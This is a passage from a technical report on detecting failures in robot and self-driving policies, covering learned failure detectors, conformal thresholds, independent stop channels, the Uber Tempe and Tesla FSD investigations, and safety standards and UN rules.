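2. At every step, record the hidden features, the numbers in the policy's last layer before it converts them into a movement.
3. Pass these features through a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and add up the numbers over the run to get a failure score.
4. Train the small network to give high scores to failed runs and low scores to successful ones.
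5. Use the scores of other successful runs to set a threshold for each moment of a run.
6. During operation, raise an alarm as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

This is one of two versions. The other uses a network with a memory instead of a running total. Each adds less than a millisecond per step.

The researchers used ROC-AUC, the AUC measure introduced earlier, to measure how well the scores separate failures from successes. Guessing would score 50 percent. SAFE averaged 78 percent on simulated tasks it had not trained on. On a real arm, it reached 87 percent on familiar tasks but only 64 percent on new ones, so a score that works well on familiar tasks may be close to guesswork on a new one.

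SAFE can catch a robot that carries on after a miss. In one simulated run, OpenVLA missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement, and SAFE's score crossed the threshold. But SAFE depends on the same representation as the policy, so it cannot detect a missed grasp that the policy's network has not encoded. One bad representation can make both fail, much as the same ice disabled two angle-of-attack vanes.

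A high score also may not reflect anything that has just happened. For π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE predicted 40 percent of failures after the first step, when the arm had barely moved. It had probably learned which tasks or starting positions often lead to failure. An operator could use such a prediction to decide whether to start a task, but not to tell whether the arm is still holding its cup.

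Two newer methods give operators more detail about the alarm. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tracks named internal features and can report, for example, that the feature for a grasped bowl never switched on. *OGAM* (2026) tracks how the policy's attention moves between the task's objects and compares this with the pattern in a successful run. But attention is a poor measure of influence, so a policy could pass that check even if the object has no effect on its movements.

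### How to set the threshold

Most of these detectors set their thresholds with conformal prediction, a method that uses past successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. The simplest version, which Huang and colleagues use, takes only the highest score from each run. With N successful runs and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of those highest scores, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

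With 99 runs and a target of 5 percent, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because of how a new successful run ranks when it is added to the 99 and all 100 runs are sorted by their highest scores. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It crosses the threshold only if it lands in the top five, which has a 5 percent chance.

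With 19 runs, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score. With fewer runs, no score is high enough to support a 5 percent target.

The 5 percent is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers could have collected. For nine out of ten of those sets, the true false-alarm rate will be between about 2 and 9 percent. At 5 percent, a robot that does 200 tasks a day would stop needlessly about ten times. If each of two cameras has its own 5 percent threshold and either can raise an alarm, the combined rate can be as high as 10 percent.

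The calculation limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that gave random scores would meet the 5 percent target and miss about 95 percent of failures.

It also assumes exchangeability, which here means that the new run could have come from the same collection as the calibration runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, and 30 of the 99 runs had a highest score between 0.50 and 0.60. If a new lamp in the workshop adds 0.10 to every score, about a third of successful runs will raise an alarm. A change that lowers the scores would instead cause missed failures, with no increase in alarms to reveal the problem. SAFE calibrated on some tasks and tested on others, and false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

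### Better training and calibration data

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tried to make SAFE work under changed conditions by adding altered runs to both its training and its calibration. To produce these runs, the researchers put extra objects in the scene, changed the background or reworded the instruction, then ran the policy again. Adding them improved failure detection in simulation and on a real arm.

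The improvement did not always make the detector useful. The researchers report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. For π0 on the real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over a wide range of thresholds. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. For π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for raising an alarm on every run. Rajaprakash and colleagues also say the added runs do not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in other ways.

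Another weakness is that SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps when the arm was still working normally. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces this labeling with two training rules. The detector's highest score in a failed run must exceed its highest in a successful run, and within a failed run, its average score after the sharpest rise must exceed the average before it. The detector can then learn roughly when a failure began without anyone marking the moment.

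| Balanced accuracy on new tasks | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| π0, simulated | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| π0.5, simulated | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real arm in a kitchen scene | 87.8% | 97.2% |

These are the best results so far for a detector of this type on a real arm, but the thresholds allowed many false alarms. Park and colleagues averaged their results over target false-alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25 percent, and few workplaces would accept a robot that stops needlessly in one out of five successful runs. The method is fast, though, taking about a millisecond per step. A general vision-language model that they used to judge the camera images took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

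In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) had people mark when the failure began in only about 15 percent of the training runs, those where the detector was least certain. On new tasks with the π0 policy, the ROC-AUC for telling normal moments from failing ones rose from 77 percent with SAFE to 91 percent. With OpenVLA, the ROC-AUC did not improve, and the scores for whole runs stayed close to chance. The same detector can therefore work well on one policy and poorly on another, so developers have to retest it when they change the policy.

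### Watching only the movements

Some monitors need no access to the policy's network or the cameras. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) measured the movement commands of three simulated policies and tested which patterns were associated with failure. The figures are ROC-AUC scores, where 50 percent is chance.

| Policy | Frequent changes of direction | Breaking a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
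| VQ-BeT | 93% | 69% |
| Diffusion Policy | 79% | 41% |
| ACT | 91% | 52% |

Frequent changes of direction suggest that the robot has not settled on an action. Speed limits, which Gupta describes as the most common safety check in code for running these models, predicted failure poorly. They are still useful because a slower arm hits things less hard, and enforcing them caused no statistically significant loss of success.

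Gupta calculated each measure over a whole run, so the results show that failed runs look different afterwards, but not that a monitor would have raised an alarm in time. Gupta acknowledges that the approach also cannot detect a smooth, confident movement towards the wrong place. The arm that carries its empty gripper to the shelf moves this way.

A robot's movements can be misleading signs of failure. *FailureSpot* first trained a detector only on signs such as sudden changes of plan or unusually large or small movements, and the detector did worse than chance on π0. π0 often fails by repeating a missed grasp, and each attempt may look normal.

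*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the images are unlike those in training and the policy's possible movements also vary widely. It predicted 91 percent of failures in the researchers' tests. Raising an alarm on either sign alone caught failures sooner but caused more false alarms. The monitor would not flag a policy that confidently repeats a familiar movement in a familiar scene, because neither sign would be present.

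### Masking a sensor during operation

A more direct way to check sensor use is to run the policy twice at the same moment, once with the real image and once with a masked one, and compare the movements it outputs. The robot carries out only the movement based on the real image. Yu and colleagues describe a similar earlier method, BYOVLA, that tests how strongly a policy responds to different parts of an image so that it can edit out distracting parts that don't matter to the task.

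The test takes computing time. In SAFE's measurements, generating ten possible movements instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. These figures are only a rough guide to the test's delay, because a masked copy also has to process a different image. If a policy takes 0.1 seconds and the masked copy runs after it on the same computer, a vehicle at 5 m/s travels another half metre before the comparison is ready. Running the test only once a second would save computing time but could delay an alarm by a second.

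The result is also hard to interpret. On a clear road, there is nothing to brake for, so a good driving policy may plan 20 m both with and without the image, and a "camera not used" alarm would go off constantly. With a stopped car 12 m ahead, a policy whose plan is only 2 m shorter with the image, as in the earlier example, would pass the test and still hit the car. A blank image may also change the network's output for reasons unrelated to the road, as it can in laboratory tests.

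Erasing only the stopped car from the image would give a clearer answer. But the monitor would need a separate detector to find the car, and a system with such a detector can check whether the planned path hits the car. That check is faster and tests what matters for safety. Live masking may be more useful for collecting evidence over many hours of operation, for example to see whether a software update has weakened the camera's effect on braking.

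### A separate channel that can stop the machine

An independent protective channel has its own sensor and computer, and a direct connection to the brakes or motors. It applies a simple rule and can override the policy, so it can still act if the policy misread an obstacle, ignored it or never received the image.

Suppose a delivery vehicle has a laser scanner that measures the distance to anything ahead. The distance it needs to stop is

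d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 3 m/s², this comes to 1.0 + 4.2 = 5.2 m. With a margin of half a metre, the channel brakes whenever something in the vehicle's path is closer than 5.7 m. Engineers can read this rule, calculate when it will act and test it with a cardboard box.

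The channel must not share a cause of failure with the policy. Glare can blind both if they use the same camera, and a crash of the policy's computer can block a stop signal that passes through it. The connection to the brakes must also come after every other program that can change the movement. Yu and colleagues exclude faults introduced after their monitor, so the monitor would not protect against a command that another program altered later.

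A simple channel can protect only against what its sensor measures and its rule covers. A scanner mounted near the ground can miss the raised tail of a lorry, and it can't tell whether an arm is carrying a cup. A rule that checks the gripper's opening could detect that the cup is missing. If the cup is 7 cm wide and the gripper has closed to 1 cm, the cup is not between the fingers, and the arm should not go to the shelf. This works for a rigid cup of known size but not for a cloth.

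Stopping is not always safe either. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. Cutting power can make a walking robot fall on someone. An arm that freezes while pressing on a person's hand keeps pressing, and a surgical robot may stop with a needle in tissue. Even for a tabletop arm, ActFovea's stop combines zero speed with the gripper's last command, so that the arm doesn't let go of an object, and it can first back the arm away slightly. ActFovea says that this stop does not guarantee against collisions.

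Engineers have to choose a safe response for each situation, such as slowing down, backing away, pulling over or handing control to a person. Some of these responses need working sensors. A car whose cameras have failed can't use them to find the hard shoulder, so it needs either another set of sensors or a human driver who has time to take over.

### Which checks catch which faults

This table compares the checks on five faults. The tests of ActFovea and the surgical monitor both included frozen cameras. Most of the other entries are inferred from how the checks work. The last column assumes a channel that measures distance without a camera. Such a channel can prevent a collision but does not identify the fault.

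| Fault | Data-health check | Prediction residual | Detector using the policy's internal state | Independent stop channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Yes, almost at once | Yes | Possibly, if similar runs were in its training | Prevents collisions |
| Frozen image | Yes, by comparing images with each other and with the robot's motion | Yes, once the view should have changed | Possibly | Prevents collisions |
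| Misaligned camera | Only if it compares the gripper's position in the image with the joint angles | Probably when the camera is knocked, less reliably afterwards | Possibly | Prevents collisions |
| Glare | Yes if many pixels are at maximum brightness, less reliably if only part of the view is affected | Probably when it starts | Possibly | Prevents collisions if the glare does not affect its sensor |
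| Healthy sensor that the policy does not use | No | No, unless something unexpected happens, such as a dropped cup | Sometimes, if the network has encoded the neglected fact | Prevents collisions, but misses errors such as an empty gripper unless it has a rule for them |

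## What have road crashes shown about sensing failures?

After a crash, investigators have to work from what the vehicle recorded, supported by simulations. How much they can learn depends on how the software was built and what it saved.

### A pedestrian detected for 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as well as eight radars and eleven cameras. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor failure during the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from over 100 m away, and tracked her until the car hit her.

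The software detected an object, classified it, predicted its path and then planned the car's movement. These were its main classifications and predictions.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
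| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. After reclassifying the woman, it usually predicted that she would stay still. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to collect new positions, it predicted that she would move along the left lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it never predicted that she would be in the car's path.

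The pedestrian's recorded positions moved across the road, so software that kept them could have estimated her direction without classifying her. The designers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians, although Uber's test drivers told investigators that they encountered people who did this. The software could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with her.

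### The delay before braking

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around the pedestrian. The system was limited to a deceleration of 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Avoiding her would have required braking beyond these limits. For such emergencies, Uber had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres.

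The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. It was designed to brake hard after the delay only if that could still prevent the crash, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the failed predictions did more harm than the delay. If the car had started braking when the delay began, about 22 m from her, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because braking within the system's limits could build up only gradually. If it had started braking 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was about 47 m away, it could have stopped within the same limits in about 42 m, before reaching her.

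NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It found that she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, among other factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

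Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Such braking resembles the independent protective channel described earlier, and it might have worked even though Uber's path predictions were wrong.

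### Why investigators could find the failed stage

Each stage of Uber's software passed a readable result to the next, and the car recorded those results, so investigators could see that the sensors had detected the woman, that the software kept changing its classification of her, and that each change erased her tracking history. In this report's terms, her position was available to the system but had almost no action authority until it was too late.

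Uber then changed the software so that it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version correctly classified the woman from 88 m away, braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. This supports the diagnosis, but Uber changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change helped.

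A car driven by a network trained end to end might record only its sensor inputs and planned path. If it hit a pedestrian, investigators could not tell from those records alone whether the network had misread the images or had encoded the pedestrian and continued anyway. In simulation, Alpamayo-1.5 appeared to do the latter with stopped obstacles. Investigators could rerun the network with the pedestrian erased from the images, but would need the exact software version and the full inputs, including the car's recent motion.

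Readable stages make a failure easier to find but do not prevent it. In Tempe, the failure came partly from how one stage passed information to the next.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. FSD senses the road only with cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

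The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after receiving reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system was engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The opening summary of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem broadly as a failure to react properly to reduced visibility.

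By March 2026, the agency had narrowed the alleged defect to the degradation detection system. The agency suspected that this system failed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver properly. The alleged defect is therefore in a runtime monitor, not in how FSD chooses its path.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, including one death. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

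Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three crashes, and it would probably not have changed the other six. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

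Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count of nine incidents may therefore be incomplete, and calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven in such conditions. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that would not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

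### The intervals NHTSA asked for

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla a list of 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long each step takes when visibility deteriorates:

- from the moment the glare, fog or dust comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until the driver receives an alert
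- from the alert until FSD disengages
- in each crash, from the last visibility alert until the impact

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a lorry that has stopped in a dust cloud, and the dust comes into view 8 seconds before the car would reach the lorry. The system takes 5 seconds to recognise the dust and another 0.5 seconds to alert the driver, which leaves 2.5 seconds, or 50 m. The driver then takes 1.5 seconds to look up and start braking, which uses up 30 m and leaves 20 m. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 29 m to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 39 km/h. If the system had recognised the dust one second sooner, the driver would have had another 20 m and could have stopped in time.

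Measuring the intervals separately also shows what needs fixing. In the example, the alert came soon after recognition, so Tesla would need to improve the detector. If the system had recognised the dust in one second but waited 4.5 seconds to sound the alert, the driver would have had just as little time, but Tesla would need to fix the rule for alerts. The interval between alert and disengagement matters because a car that disengages as soon as it sounds the alert may travel 30 m before the driver takes control. NHTSA therefore also asked whether FSD brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement.

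An alert helps only if the driver notices it. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety studies. It said that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. It also asked about public statements that might give drivers too much confidence, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision.

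Some of NHTSA's requests concern false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay its braking. The agency asked how often Tesla's poor-visibility detector was right, raised a false alarm or missed poor visibility. It also asked whether changes meant to reduce needless braking had made the system miss more real hazards.

### Tesla's case for cameras

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a processing method called direct photon counting, which uses the camera sensor's raw light readings, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The claim is plausible if the raw readings still contain detail that ordinary image processing would discard. The method would help less in thick fog or dust, which scatter or block the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and for its view of whether the method would have improved FSD's response in each crash.

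Musk has also argued that using several kinds of sensor can make a car less safe because conflicting readings confuse the system, according to an AI-written article on the Chinese site Sina (试驾备忘录, 2026, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*). The article also says Tesla developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it after concluding that cameras alone worked better overall. In November 2026, Tesla released a version of FSD that changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather.

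The Tempe crash gives this argument some support. Uber's radar estimated the woman's speed at first detection, but the software lost that estimate when the lidar detected her as a new, unknown object. On the other hand, the radar and lidar detected her more than three seconds before she became visible in the forward camera's recording, an early warning that the software combining their readings did not use effectively. Today's cameras may do better at night than that one did in 2018.

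The agency also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to the limits of sensing with cameras alone, but readers cannot tell from the title what Tesla's engineers found or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

### An open investigation is not a finding

NHTSA has raised concerns about the detection system but has not concluded that it is defective. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). On the day it sent its requests to Tesla, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

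Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline for the request about false braking to 23 September (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation was still under way on 5 December 2026, according to the Sina article. Outsiders have little information in the meantime, partly because federal crash records are heavily redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026) also raise this problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA filings*.

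### Could the camera see the hazard?

The public evidence on Tesla does not show that FSD failed to act on something its cameras had captured clearly. Glare, fog and dust can completely hide a vehicle from the cameras, and then the car needs to slow down, warn the driver early or have another sensor that works in those conditions. If the vehicle is visible in the image but the driving policy doesn't act on it, clearer images or a radar may not help, because the policy may not use those either.

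The agency has asked for material that could distinguish these cases, including the original video from each crash, video annotated by Tesla and FSD's planned path. If people can't see the vehicle ahead in the original video, the camera's view was probably too poor, although the raw sensor data may contain more than the video. If they can see it but FSD did not detect it, the software probably misread the image. If FSD detected the vehicle and still planned a path through it, the detection had too little influence on the plan. Rerunning FSD on the video with the vehicle erased could confirm that.

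## What do current rules and standards require?

NHTSA sent its questions to Tesla after cars had crashed. Other rules apply before a vehicle or robot goes into use, so they could expose a policy that neglects a working sensor before anyone gets hurt. For example, a car approaching a stopped vehicle in daylight might brake too late because its planned speed depends almost entirely on its recent speed, even though its camera works and its network has encoded the stopped vehicle.

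The direct way to find this fault is a matched-pair test, which compares the car's plans with and without the stopped vehicle. None of the finished rules and standards described below specifically requires this test. Some could still reveal the fault, because they require tests with obstacles, evidence for a manufacturer's safety claims, or reports of dangerous driving after sale.

### Hazards with and without a malfunction

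The main international standards for vehicle safety cover malfunctions separately from hazards that arise while every part works as built. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and carmakers often require their suppliers to follow them.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. The rating gives a safety level from A to D, where D is the strictest. The target at level D is for the design to handle at least 99 percent of the hardware faults that could cause the hazard on their own, and the target at level C is 97 percent. The distance sensor in the earlier coverage table, at 98 percent, would meet the target for C but not for D, provided the table listed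 all its faults.

This work would catch a broken camera wire or a frozen image. In the example of the late-braking car, nothing has broken, and the computer runs the network as the developers trained it. Braking late is arguably a malfunction, because the standard's definition includes unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. But a network trained end to end usually has no written requirement for how much the camera should affect the car's speed. Engineers can write a requirement for the whole car, such as "stop for stationary vehicles", but breaking it would show only that the car failed, not that the camera had too little influence.

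ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification is incomplete or the system's performance is limited. For example, a camera may work as built but be unable to show a lorry against a low sun. In the standard's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes such a limit. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and then search for unknown ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

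| What goes wrong | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| The camera freezes | Covered | Not its subject |
| Low sun hides the stopped vehicle | Not its subject | Covered |
| The network misreads a clear image | Usually not its subject | Covered |
| The network encodes the vehicle but the plan hardly changes | Usually not its subject | Covered, if developers find it |

A disregarded sensor therefore falls within ISO 21448, but developers can follow the standard and still miss the problem. People looking for triggering conditions naturally start with scenes that are hard to sense, such as fog, glare and strange objects. A stopped car in daylight is easy to sense, yet the failure appears when a vehicle approaches one at a steady speed, which recordings rarely show.

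Developers can also test sensing and decision-making separately, as ISO 21448 suggests, and see both pass. Alpamayo-1.5 could encode an obstacle and plan a safe stop, yet it still hit the obstacle, and only a test of the connection between sensing and decision-making could have found the fault.

### Standards for AI and for safety cases

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers wrong or inadequate outputs from an AI component as well as hardware faults and development mistakes. Developers set safety requirements for the component, check whether the training data suit those requirements, and gather evidence that the component meets them.

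A developer could use this process to require sensor grounding. For example, it could require a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s to shorten its planned distance from 20 m to 10 m when a stopped car appears 12 m ahead. The delivery vehicle in the earlier example would fail this requirement. But ISO/PAS 8800 leaves such requirements to the developer, and a developer who has not thought of this failure may not write one.

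UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out how to build a safety case for an autonomous product. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. The standard lists topics that developers must address or justify leaving out. It requires an independent assessment but does not set a pass mark for driving.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car stops for stationary vehicles. As evidence, it reports that the network detects 99 percent of them and that the car's planned paths closely match those of human drivers. Both figures can be true of a car that brakes too late. The manufacturer is assuming that detecting a vehicle affects the plan, and neither figure supports that assumption. A good assessor would ask for evidence of that effect, but a less careful one might accept the two figures.

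### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, from UN News, calls them the first global regulations for such systems. There are two because countries work under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 also serves countries with other systems, including the United States. Both cover only systems that perform the whole driving task, which excludes those a driver must supervise, such as Tesla's FSD.

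Regulation 185 was not yet in force on 5 December 2026. According to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. It would then take effect at once, about the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Members that object, or give notice that they will not apply it yet, are not bound on that date. The global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't.

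Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on companies' safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This account comes from *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks and summarises UN vehicle documents.

Under the driving requirements, a system must "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving, and its driving must not cause a collision, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley. A car that brakes late for a visible vehicle breaks both requirements, but the texts set no general numerical limits for how soon or how strongly a car must respond.

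They also require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that this standard has no objective measure. Consumer Reports (2026) supports strong rules but made a similar criticism. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance lets manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison and treats no single method as best. A manufacturer could therefore compare overall crash rates, which might hide a weakness that appears only with stopped vehicles.

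### What the UN rules would reveal before approval

The rules include requirements for sensor failures and other faults. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* interprets "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" as any failure in the system's ability to drive in its intended conditions, including faults within the system itself. Read literally, that could include a driving policy that disregards its camera. But a car can respond to a fault only if something on board detects it, and the health and prediction checks described earlier would both miss this one.

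The safety case offers a better chance of verifying that a vehicle acts on what its sensors report, because authorities can test its claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor doing confirmatory testing chooses scenarios based partly on the manufacturer's safety claims and may run them in simulation. The scenarios can be inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the system is designed for. An assessor could therefore run a test with a stopped vehicle in an ordinary lane, repeat it without the vehicle and compare the results. The rules allow this comparison but leave the choice to the assessor.

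Even without the second run, a stopped vehicle on a test track is a useful test. The car approaches at a steady speed, so it will crash if it continues its recent motion instead of responding to the obstacle. A failure reveals a problem that might not have shown up in recorded drives. However, a car that passes may have learned to brake for the particular dummies that test tracks use, so the assessor would need to vary the object and its distance. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 59 percent strongly supported a similar "vision test" in which automated vehicles must detect and respond to things on the road as well as people do.

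Manufacturers may combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and must show that their simulations are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that these requirements extend to the qualifications of individual staff. Credibility matters a great deal for matched pairs because they are easiest to build in a simulator. A simulator may reproduce braking distances accurately but produce images that the network processes differently from real ones. Cercola and colleagues encountered this problem when decoders trained on one simulator's images failed on another's. For a test of sensor use, a manufacturer would therefore need to show both that the simulated car moves realistically and that the network encodes simulated and real obstacles in similar ways.

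Audits examine the company's safety management. An auditor could ask whether the company looks for inputs that its network neglects, who reviews the results and who can delay a release. A well-run company is more likely to find neglected inputs, but an audit of its procedures does not test how the network behaves.

In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, Japan proposed studying whether systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task need their own provisions. It was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model makes decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. The group responsible for revising the rules is due to hold its first official meeting on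 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its final proposals.

A November 2026 revision of the guidance that accompanies the rules explains that driving in "real time" may combine sensor readings with other information, such as maps, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models. This is sensible, since a map can show a junction that a lorry hides from the camera. But the explanation doesn't limit how much a car may rely on stored information, and Löwens and colleagues showed that a planner can rely on it heavily and still score well on NAVSIM. The guidance is not binding, and the UN forum had not yet given it final approval in November.

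### Recording and reporting after approval

Vehicles under the UN rules must store data about their automated driving. In May 2026, the drafters proposed that the global regulation require images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes. The UN working party adopted a revised version. Seven seconds of images before the crash in Tempe would have covered the whole period in which Uber's car tracked the woman.

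Stored images would let investigators judge whether the hazard was visible. To learn whether the network used the images, investigators would have to rerun it with the hazard erased, which requires stored images close enough to the ones it received. Compressed video that is clear enough for a person to judge may differ too much from those originals for this test.

Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles and report dangerous events. Proposed guidance lists hardware failures, lost redundancy and reduced computing ability among the reportable faults, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The car that brakes late has none of these faults. A separate proposal lists "systematic or repeated deviations" from the driving requirements as reportable failures, also according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under that proposal, a manufacturer that found its cars repeatedly braking late for stopped vehicles would have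 to report it even without identifying a broken part.

The manufacturer has to notice the pattern first. The European Commission has presented research on warning signs that could help, such as driving too close to the vehicle ahead. In data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. Cars that brake late would often get close to the vehicle ahead. The manufacturer could tell from this that something was wrong, but not whether the cars misread the vehicles ahead, disregarded them or had weak brakes.

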